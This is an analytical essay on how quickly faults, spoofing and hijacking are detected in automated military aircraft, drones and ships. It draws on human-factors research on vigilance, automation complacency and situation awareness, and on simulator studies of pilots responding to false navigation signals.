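# Detection Delay in Highly Automated Military Systems

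## What is detection delay, and why might automation lengthen it?

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or an attack until a person or an automatic monitor detects that something is wrong. It matters for military aircraft, drones and missiles because they move fast, often carry explosives and, in many cases, fly without a crew. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, using its sensors and programming. They found that military systems already use it for movement, targeting and managing their own condition, and that it is spreading partly because militaries hope to save manpower. If it does save manpower, fewer people will watch more machines, but it is hard to establish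 whether anyone will then take longer to notice that a machine has failed or been stolen.

### From onset to intervention

Noticing a fault is one step in a longer sequence:

1. Onset: a sensor freezes, a program hits an error, or an attacker's first false signal reaches the receiver.
2. Detection: a person or a monitor registers that something is wrong.
3. Diagnosis: a person or a program works out what is wrong, for example that an error in position comes from false signals and not from a broken instrument.
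4. Decision: someone, or some rule in the software, selects a response.
5. Effective intervention: the response takes hold, and the system either comes back under control or stops.

Detection delay is the gap between onset and detection. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper by engineers from industry and from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explain why the other steps matter as well. They describe a race. The effects of a failure spread towards the point where the system can no longer do its job, and the response succeeds only if the whole loop finishes first. With "time to criticality" for the time available, the condition is:

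detection delay + diagnosis + decision + response < time to criticality

Each step in the loop can succeed only if the one before it did, so their chances of success multiply. The fault must be of a kind the detector can pick up, the detector must work, and the diagnosis, decision and response must each be right. If each of these five conditions had a 95% chance of being met (an invented figure), the whole loop would succeed about 77% of the time. NASA acknowledges in a note to one of its software requirements that some catastrophic faults will not be detected in time, and that recovery may be impossible even from a fault that is.

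Detecting a failure quickly therefore does not ensure that people will understand or correct it in time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a February 2016 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects several examples. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within eleven seconds, but then misread what the aircraft was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, yet they and ground control needed 17 minutes to trace the odd instrument readings to their source. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators reacted to a cooling failure within seconds, but took eight minutes to find a wrongly closed valve and two hours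 and twenty minutes to find a second valve that was stuck open. In all three cases, people were present and knew early on that something was wrong.

### Hijacking, spoofing and component failure

How hard a fault is to notice depends partly on what kind of fault it is.

In a hijacking, an unauthorised party takes over some or all of the commands to a system. On 16 November 2026 the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have done this to an American MQM-170, a small drone that its maker describes as a low-cost aerial target. According to Naval Today's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the IRGC said it had disrupted the drone's control systems, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact south of Qeshm Island. This is the IRGC's own account, and US Central Command had rejected a similar claim in late October, according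 to *بازتعریف معادله جنگ الکترونیک ایران در برابر محور آمریکا-اسرائیل* in Kayhan, a newspaper close to the Iranian state.

Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real, most often imitations of satellite-navigation signals such as those of the American GPS. The best-known military example is also an Iranian claim. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011, and Kayhan attributes the capture to false navigation data that led the drone to land in Iran. The evidence that spoofing can work in principle is better. Wattan News Agency's *كيف سيطرت إيران على المسيرة الأمريكية "إم كيو إم*, an Arabic explainer on the MQM-170 case, reports that a team at the University of Texas at Austin misled a drone's navigation with false civil GPS signals in June 2012. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are harder to imitate, so the Texas test does not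 establish what happened to the RQ-170.

Spoofing is much harder to detect than plain jamming. Jamming drowns the real signal in noise, so commands stop arriving or the operator's video cuts out, and somebody is likely to notice. Wattan News Agency compares a spoofed drone to a driver whose car runs perfectly while the map on the dashboard shows the wrong place. The flight software works correctly but uses bad information. Because no part has broken, a monitor that looks only for broken parts won't detect the problem. If the operator's map takes its position from the same receiver, it will show the drone on course.

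In a component failure, a part, a sensor or a program stops working correctly without an attacker causing it. In 2007 a software fault crippled the computers of eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line over the Pacific. Scharre describes a shutdown of all onboard computer systems, while *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists the loss of navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. Any pilot would notice a failure on that scale, but smaller software errors are easier to miss, and there are many of them. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even that rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

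Outsiders often cannot tell what kind of fault they are seeing. On the night of 30 August 2024, a public flight-tracking site showed an American RQ-4B Global Hawk drone flying erratically near Estonia. Kyiv Post's *Russia Disrupts Global Hawk UAV Mission Over Baltic Sea* reported a suspected Russian electronic attack and said that the US Air Force and NATO had not commented. The drone returned safely. The erratic track could have come from jamming, spoofing or bad tracking data.

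In an invented example, a false signal pushes a vehicle sideways at 5 metres a second. After one minute the vehicle is 300 metres off course, after ten minutes 3 kilometres, and after two hours 36 kilometres. A monitor that raises an alarm at 300 metres would catch this drift after one minute. If the attacker pushed the vehicle sideways at a tenth of that speed, the same monitor would need ten minutes, but the vehicle would be no further off course when the alarm came. A longer delay therefore does not always mean more harm, because the harm also depends on how fast the error grows and on what the vehicle might hit or fly into on the way.

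### Scharre's argument about time and damage

Scharre built his account of risk on this link between time and harm. According to Gizmodo, he had earlier worked in the office of the US Secretary of Defense, where he helped shape policy on uncrewed and autonomous weapons. He distinguishes three ways in which a person can control a machine:

- In semi-autonomous operation, with a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it goes on.
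- In supervised autonomous operation, with a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself unless a person who is watching halts it.
- In fully autonomous operation, with the human out of the loop, no person can watch and intervene in time.

For Scharre, the relevant difference between semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation is the time between a failure and the corrective action. A semi-autonomous machine pauses after every task, so a person has a regular opportunity to stop it. Under supervised operation, a fault continues while data crosses the communications link and while the person works out that the behaviour is wrong and what to do about it. Under fully autonomous operation, it can continue until the task ends. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner doesn't find out whether it worked until they come home.

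Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how long correction takes and on the inherent hazard of the task, meaning what could happen if the machine does the task wrongly in its particular setting. A toaster can fail for a long time without much consequence. A driverless car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. For weapons, Scharre adds the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can cover.

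Scharre compares two real weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack whatever radar it finds in a wide area. If both had the same flaw and mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to come across a wrong target, though each weapon can destroy only one. A reusable drone that hunted radars without supervision, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep attacking targets until it ran out of missiles. Identical weapons also run the same software, so a flaw that nobody has noticed in one is present in all of them.

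Supervision can lose its advantage when a system acts faster than a person can respond. In a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, an inattentive person with a steering wheel has what Scharre calls "merely the illusion of control". *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, raises the opposite worry. Its example is Phalanx, the last-ditch gun defence of US Navy ships against missiles, where waiting for a crew member's approval may make that person a liability.

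Scharre qualifies his own scheme by noting that a person in the loop or on the loop may learn that the system is failing only after the failure has occurred. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The Patriot needed human approval to fire, but nobody noticed the error before the operator approved the shot, and the Tornado's crew died. According to Scharre, people did halt the system quickly once the error became apparent, and his proposals for stopping a failing weapon rely on people playing that role.

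Scharre reasons about how control works and illustrates his argument with accidents, but he did not measure how long people take to notice a fault under each kind of control. His interval is also longer than detection delay because it includes the time until corrective action. A fully autonomous drone might detect its own fault in a second and still have no way to report it. The type of control therefore limits how soon a person can act, but does not determine how soon a person or the system detects the fault.

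### What "fewer operators" can mean

The phrase "fewer operators" conflates three variables that can change separately: where the person is, how much of the task the machine does, and how many vehicles each person watches. For example, an airliner on autopilot is highly automated but still has pilots on board, largely in case the automation fails.

Scharre quotes an episode from the Kosovo war that shows the reverse combination. On 17 April 1999, an officer in an American F-15E was steering a missile towards a suspected radar using the picture from the missile's infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he turned the missile into an empty field. Nobody was on board the missile, but the officer was steering it by hand and watching nothing else, and he caught the mistake about nine seconds after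 the picture cleared.

Moving the person off the vehicle means that nobody on board can see, hear or feel a fault. Johnson and colleagues count people looking out of windows among the sensing parts of a detection system, along with instruments and software. A remote operator gets only what the sensors record and the link carries. If nobody is watching, any fault the vehicle doesn't detect itself goes unnoticed until it returns.

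Automation can also vary by function, since a drone can fly itself and still leave every targeting decision to a person. One of the functions that Boulanin and Verbruggen list is health management, the automatic monitoring of a system's own condition, and automating more of it could well shorten the delay. Automating the main task may lengthen it, partly because of the psychological effects of watching a reliable machine and partly because operators may not know what to expect from it. An observer needs an expectation to see that something is unexpected, and Johnson and colleagues make this a condition of detecting any anomaly. But as Scharre points out, people hand a task to an autonomous system so that it can respond to situations they did not foresee. When a drone that plans its own route turns suddenly, the operator may have no way of knowing whether it is avoiding a threat or following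 a false signal.

An operator who supervises more vehicles has less attention for each. One who checks ten displays in turn, for thirty seconds each, returns to any given display after four and a half minutes. If the vehicle in the earlier example began to drift just as the operator looked away, it would be 1.35 kilometres off course by then. This too is only an illustration, and a good alarm would change the result completely.

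Some advocates consider the question largely settled. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that human-on-the-loop oversight collapses under realistic conditions, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify a targeting algorithm's failures in real time. The claim concerns how unreliable detection is now, and it could be true even if detection were no better with a full crew and less automation.

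The thesis is that detection delay grows as machines do more of the work and fewer people watch them. One objection is that crews on board also miss faults, sometimes for hours. The other is that automatic monitors can detect some faults faster than any person.

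## Why do people notice faults later when a machine does most of the work?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and their work offers four explanations for late detection. People pay less attention to rare signals the longer they monitor for them (the vigilance decrement). They check a machine less often once it has proved reliable (automation complacency). People who no longer operate a system themselves lose track of what it is doing. Those who no longer practise a task gradually forget what normal operation looks like, so abnormal operation stops standing out. These changes take anything from minutes to years, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

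### Attention fades during a long watch

In the Second World War, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts. According to Noyes, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that they were missing many targets after a fairly short time on duty. The Royal Air Force asked him to study the problem, and he built the clock test, a simple imitation of a radar display. A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped a double step. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. In results published in 1948, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly until the session ended. A telephone call during the watch improved performance for a time, so tired eyes were probably not the whole explanation.

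Two different changes could produce such a decline. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of these tasks, the watcher may lose sensitivity, so that a real signal becomes harder to tell from the normal movement of the display. Or the watcher may want more evidence before reporting a signal. Suppose normal movement produces an impression that varies around 0 and a real signal produces one that varies around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A watcher who reports anything above 1 catches 84% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of the normal movements. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the watcher catches only 69% of the signals and false alarms fall to 7%, although they can tell the two apart as well as before.

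People with a higher threshold still notice a growing fault, but they notice it later because it has to become larger before they report it. In the earlier example of a vehicle that drifts sideways at 5 metres a second, a watcher who wants to see 450 metres of error instead of 300 will report the fault after 90 seconds instead of 60.

Automation tends to recreate the conditions of the clock test. When the machine nearly always works, the person has little to do except wait for a rare fault. Researchers have since found the vigilance decrement in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, operate semi-automated trains and supervise industrial processes. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, conclude that it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly and correctly identify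 a problem. Mackworth's result is milder, since his volunteers still caught most of the double jumps late in the session. But they knew exactly what to look for and saw it many times. A drone operator may meet a particular fault once in a career and not know beforehand what it will look like on the screen.

### People check a reliable machine less often

A person monitoring a machine can also miss a fault because they are looking elsewhere. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied this with a simple flight simulation in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center. Twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel tanks by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted out of range. Usually the computer caught the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the gauge in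 four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the gauge and press a key before the fault reset itself.

For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

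In the first ten minutes, detection did not differ significantly between the constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups. In all eleven later blocks, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the computer's failures. Detection rose above 80% after the fourth block in the alternating group but stayed low in the constant group. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not match the alternating group.

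Whether the constant automation caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults made no measurable difference. People seem to have relaxed when the machine behaved consistently, even if it missed nearly half the faults. But with so few people in each subgroup, the experimenters could easily have missed a modest difference.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people and four 30-minute sessions. The effect appeared after about 20 minutes under automation, and only when participants had other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. Mackworth's volunteers got worse even with only one task, but his sessions lasted four times as long, and a double jump was over in a moment, whereas a faulty gauge stayed out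 of range for ten seconds.

If complacency is a choice about where to direct attention, it can be sensible. Someone who checks a gauge every ten seconds will find a lasting fault after five seconds on average, because the fault begins at a random point between two checks. Checking once a minute raises the average to 30 seconds. If the machine almost never fails and the steering needs constant attention, checking once a minute may still be the better plan.

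Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, every missed malfunction counts as complacency, even if the operator divided their attention well. To show that an operator checked too rarely, an experimenter would first have to work out how often the operator should have checked.

### People who stop acting lose track of the situation

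An operator looking at the right display may still miss a fault if they lack an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Endsley calls this picture situation awareness in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next.

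A person who steers keeps updating their understanding of the situation, because they have to read the current state to choose each control movement and can then check the response against what they expected. When the machine steers, the person doesn't need to predict the response, so they may not realise that it was wrong. Endsley describes this as a change from active to passive processing and lists it as a cause of lost awareness, alongside poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback that reaches the operator. Her concept therefore overlaps with the vigilance decrement and with complacency, and an experimenter who finds that awareness has fallen can't be sure which of them is responsible.

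Endsley's main example is the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali in Colombia. The crew entered "R" into the flight computer for a navigation point called Rozo, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a point near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, then steered back towards their course. The aircraft was descending throughout, and Endsley finds no indication that the crew knew how close they were to the mountains. They had noticed the wrong turn fairly soon, but their navigation display, which showed the route clearly, lacked the terrain information they needed to survive.

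In a 1995 laboratory study, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the link between awareness and recovery. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then had the system fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept, so Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation.

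In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They tested 30 people with these jobs split between human and computer in different ways. Automating the last job helped people most while everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Endsley reports that recovery was slowest when people could queue up tasks in advance and leave the computer to work through them. Yet awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, so low awareness may be only part of the reason people recover slowly.

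### People who stop practising lose their sense of what is normal

The best-known argument about lost skill comes from "Ironies of Automation" (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it can't handle a situation. Taking over requires a feel for how the system responds and quick recall of what to do, and people acquire both by doing the job regularly. Since the machine now handles all the ordinary cases, the operator steps in only for unusual and difficult ones. As the automation improves, the operator gets less practice and faces harder cases. Endsley credits Bainbridge with a related observation, that automation helps least when workload is highest.

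Practice matters for detection too, because people recognise abnormal behaviour by comparing it with what they expect. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles and the early-warning radars had not picked any up, as War on the Rocks recounts. An officer who had only ever confirmed that the system's status light was green might have had no such expectation to compare the report with.

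Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing of a drone, the autopilot applies more and more correction to keep the drone level. The operator sees a level aircraft until the correction reaches its limit, and by then there may be little time to act. A pilot holding the stick would have felt the growing pull. Unless the display shows how much correction the autopilot is applying, even an alert operator has no sign of trouble.

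Bainbridge's claim about skill is hard to test in a laboratory, because a trained operator would lose skill over months or years, and participants in the complacency experiments spent two hours in total with the automation. The claim is plausible, but short experiments cannot measure how much of the delay in a real control room comes from lost practice.

Machine learning may also delay detection, because a system that continues to learn can change how it behaves. Its operators could practise every week and still have an outdated sense of what is normal. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, says that operators of such systems will need extra training to form a correct idea of how the system behaves and how far to trust it.

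### What 18 experiments found about more automation

Individual experiments on levels of automation have given conflicting results. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They distinguished four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage, more stages, or a larger share of the work within a stage.

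For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and again by result, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means the rankings agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship between them.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
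| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The evidence on workload and awareness is less clear. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

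The step from analysing information to selecting an action seemed to matter most. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. An operator still chooses what to do when a program marks a possible radar site on a map, but if the program selects the target and the operator approves it, the program has already made the choice, even though a human is still in the loop.

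The −0.90 is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments contributed a figure for performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), describes the earlier evidence as somewhat mixed. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but little data supports it. These figures also don't show how large the effects are. Because the meta-analysis uses only rankings, a slowdown of half a second counts the same as one of half an hour if both are statistically significant.

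Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex real work. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from so many interactions that researchers should study the work itself and draw design principles from that. The 18 experiments give some support to this doubt, because 14 of them used students as participants. Three used experts in realistic simulations of drone control, air traffic control or flying. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

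There is a further gap in the research on weapons that use AI. Puscas notes that most research concerns automation, meaning systems that behave predictably, and much less concerns autonomous systems, which are harder to predict. She still considers the older automation research relevant because operators can't always tell which kind of system they have.

### Automation can also free people to notice

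An operator who doesn't have to steer by hand can pay attention to other things. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do the steering, gauge and fuel tasks together, in ten-minute blocks that went from manual to partly automated and back to manual. When the computer took over steering or fuel, people reacted faster to faulty gauges. They also seemed to catch more of the faults, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

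The benefit shrank as people became more practised, probably because the manual tasks then took up less of their attention. Returning to manual control caused no lasting drop in performance, but the automation had only been on for ten minutes at a time. People also supervised the automated tasks poorly, reporting only 50% of the small irregularities planted in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They had little reason to look for these, since the experimenters deliberately did not ask about them after every block. Even so, the experiment suggests that automating one task can make people quicker to notice faults in another while they miss much of what happens in the automated task.

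Older experiments had already given conflicting results. Wickens and Colin Kessel found around 1980 that volunteers who steered by hand noticed a sudden change in how the controls responded sooner than volunteers who watched an autopilot steer. Those steering could feel the change through the stick. Arye Ephrath and colleagues found the opposite in simulated landings, where pilots flying by hand had little capacity left to watch for failures. The difference in workload could explain the conflict. A person who is steering has better information about the task, but this helps only if steering leaves some attention free.

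Research on partly automated cars has not settled the matter either. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some researchers found partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

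How soon people notice a fault probably depends largely on how they use the attention that automation frees. A drone operator may find a fault sooner if they use that attention to compare the navigation data with the camera picture, but later if they are given a second drone to supervise.

### Few of these experiments timed detection

Only some of these studies measured detection delay, and their results conflict. Wickens and Kessel found that people noticed faults faster when they steered by hand. When Parasuraman and colleagues automated the steering and fuel tasks, however, people noticed faults faster with a computer steering.

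Mackworth's decline was in the share of signals that people reported. The main result on complacency is also a share, the proportion of failures that participants caught within ten seconds. Constant reliability made no difference to how quickly they reacted to the failures they caught.

Endsley and Kiris measured how long people took to decide after the expert system had failed, and Endsley and Kaber measured how well people recovered. Both results concern what happens after detection. So does the −0.34 in the meta-analysis, which measures how well people did the task by hand once the automation had broken down completely. The awareness measure comes closer to detection, since in some experiments it included failures to respond to a problem that the automation had not flagged, but its results were also the most divided.

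When operators detect a smaller share of faults, they can also take longer to notice them, but how much longer depends on what happens after the first miss. If an operator has an 80% chance of noticing a lasting fault in any ten-second period, and each period is independent, they will need 1.25 periods on average, or 12.5 seconds. If the chance falls to 40%, the average rises to 25 seconds, which would rarely matter for a drone cruising at high altitude. But the periods may not be independent. An operator who overlooks a gauge because they have stopped checking it will probably overlook it in the next ten seconds too, and perhaps for the next hour. In the complacency experiments, every fault ended after ten seconds, so nobody knows how long the participants who missed one would have kept missing it.

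## How quickly does a crew on board notice?

Student pilots in a 2025 simulator experiment responded to false GPS data after 47 seconds on average. In 1995 the officers of a cruise ship sailed for more than 33 hours without noticing that their GPS receiver had lost its satellite signal. Both groups had other working instruments that contradicted the bad data. Much of the difference in delay came from how soon the contradiction became obvious and whether anyone looked for it.

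### What people on board can sense

Unlike a remote operator, people on board can feel the vehicle move, hear its engines, look outside and read instruments that may not transmit to the ground. How much this helps depends on the kind of fault. The entries below are based on general reasoning, not measurements.

| Cue on board | Hijacking | Spoofing | Component failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, such as a lurch or a pull on the controls | Reveals a sharp manoeuvre that nobody on board commanded | Rarely helps, because the vehicle drifts or turns gently | Reveals many engine and control failures, but not a dead sensor |
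| Sound, vibration and smell | Reveal an unexpected change in engine power | Rarely help | Reveal a rough engine or a fire |
| The view outside | Reveals a wrong heading or destination | Reveals a wrong position once a landmark is in sight | Reveals visible damage and some instrument errors |
| Independent instruments, such as a compass | Reveal an unexpected course or speed | Contradict the false data | Contradict the broken instrument |

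Spoofing gives people on board the fewest cues. They can feel acceleration but not position, so a ship drifting slowly off course feels the same as one on course. Pilots in cloud can even miss a slow, steady turn.

The view outside helps only if the crew can see something recognisable. An instrument provides an independent check only if its data come from a different source, and even then someone has to compare the readings.

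### Student pilots responded within a minute

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Each flew three short trips in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft:

- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers, false distances, times and headings led towards the wrong one of two airports.
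- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading that led to the wrong one of two parallel runways.
- On a flight out of Daytona Beach, the speed reading dropped to zero.

The seven beginners took 52.3 seconds on average to respond. The 14 intermediate pilots, who had a private licence, took 46.9 seconds, and the nine advanced pilots, who had a commercial licence or an instructor rating, took 42.0 seconds. The overall average was 46.7 seconds.

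Students who responded had not necessarily identified the cause. All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Some then followed the wrong procedure, and some got into danger, for example by flying too low on the approach or slowing enough to risk a stall. More experienced pilots managed the situation better and were more likely to radio for help, but Durieux and colleagues found little awareness of GPS spoofing at any level of experience.

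The students' first guess was reasonable, because a pilot whose airspeed suddenly drops to zero has good grounds to suspect the instrument. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, so false GPS signals would not change that reading, but on the Tampa and Daytona Beach flights the experimenters falsified it. A pilot will also notice a sudden drop in airspeed far sooner than a slow drift in position. The average of 46.7 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how soon a pilot would notice an attacker who shifts the position gradually.

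A real crew might notice sooner than the students did, because the students had no alarms and no air traffic controller to tell them they were off course. But the students may also have had an easier task in some ways, because the simulator could not falsify the map display, which kept showing the aircraft's true track. They had also just answered questions about GPS and its risks, which may have put them on their guard.

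The effect of experience is also uncertain. Durieux and colleagues call it highly significant, with an F statistic of 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. But for three groups with 30 pilots in total, the usual critical value is about 3.35, while 7.71 is the value for two groups with six data points in total.

One such test, with the experience levels (1, 2 and 3) as the first group and the three average times as the second, gives an F of about 221.7. This is almost exactly the printed result, and rounding of the averages can explain the small difference. If this was the test used, it showed only that 52, 47 and 42 are larger than 1, 2 and 3. Advanced pilots may well be ten seconds faster than beginners, but this test can't establish that.

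### Professional pilots also misread false signals

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) falsified the signal from a ground radio beacon rather than GPS. They analysed the flying of 21 qualified pilots, who believed the study was about cockpit design. The pilots steered by hand towards Munich and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before the beacon. For ten of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round 8 miles from the beacon, as if they had already passed it.

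Six of the ten pilots turned too early when they had no warning. Three of the same ten did so when an air traffic controller had told them that their aircraft might be under cyber attack. With so few pilots, this difference was not statistically significant. But among the 11 pilots whose beacon worked normally, three turned at the wrong point after a false warning, and none did without one.

The pilots who turned early reacted as soon as they saw the needle move. They believed they had overshot the turn and did not notice a fault in the signal. A quick reaction can therefore mean that the deception has worked. Gontar and colleagues did not measure how long the pilots took to realise that the beacon was wrong, but found that the pilots did not consider a cyber attack when they tried to explain the problem.

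Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, came closer to measuring the delay. They recruited 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 and simulated three attacks. In one, the attacker imitated the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. The false beam led to a point 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway, which put the aircraft 107 metres too high throughout the descent without setting off an alarm.

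All 30 pilots eventually noticed. Four corrected their height and landed. The other 26 broke off the approach at an average height of 930 feet, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many said that everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high. Smith and colleagues report heights rather than detection times, so the delay can only be estimated roughly. An aircraft that starts to follow the false beam at 3,000 feet (an assumed figure) and descends at 700 feet a minute reaches 930 feet after about three minutes.

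The pilots' delay depended heavily on when the lights came into view. Some pilots pointed out that in very poor visibility they would have had few other references. A beam that ended short of the runway would have been even more dangerous, because the approach could look normal until very late.

In another attack, the pilots heard a false alarm that the ground was too close. Twenty of the 30 broke off the landing, most of them before descending another 100 feet, which takes about nine seconds at the same rate. But they were obeying the false alarm quickly, as the attacker wants. Pilots took longest to recognise false collision alerts. They obeyed an average of 4.5 of these, with steep climbs and descents, before turning the alerts down.

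These pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, so they were probably more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary flight. They also had no second pilot to check the instruments. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), a related paper from the same group, describes 30 airline pilots and attacks on the same three systems. It is probably an earlier account of the same experiment, not independent confirmation.

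### The Royal Majesty: 33 hours off course

Pilots in a simulator expect something to happen within minutes. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the best-documented case of a long detection delay with people on board.

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. A map on the radar screen showed the ship's progress. The bridge also had a receiver for Loran-C, an older navigation system that uses radio stations on land.

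At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the GPS receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable had worked loose. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's compass and speed. The estimate did not include wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-south-west, so the map still showed the ship on its planned route.

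Several safeguards could have exposed the error, and all of them failed:

- The receiver itself detected the loss of signal. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, but according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), it stood behind a wall, about 15 feet from the navigation console. The installer had not connected it to a louder alarm.
- The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for this mark.
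- The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two had differed by more than 200 metres. Both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed.
- The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed as well.

By the end, the ship was 17 nautical miles off course. It had drifted at an average of about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on board to feel.

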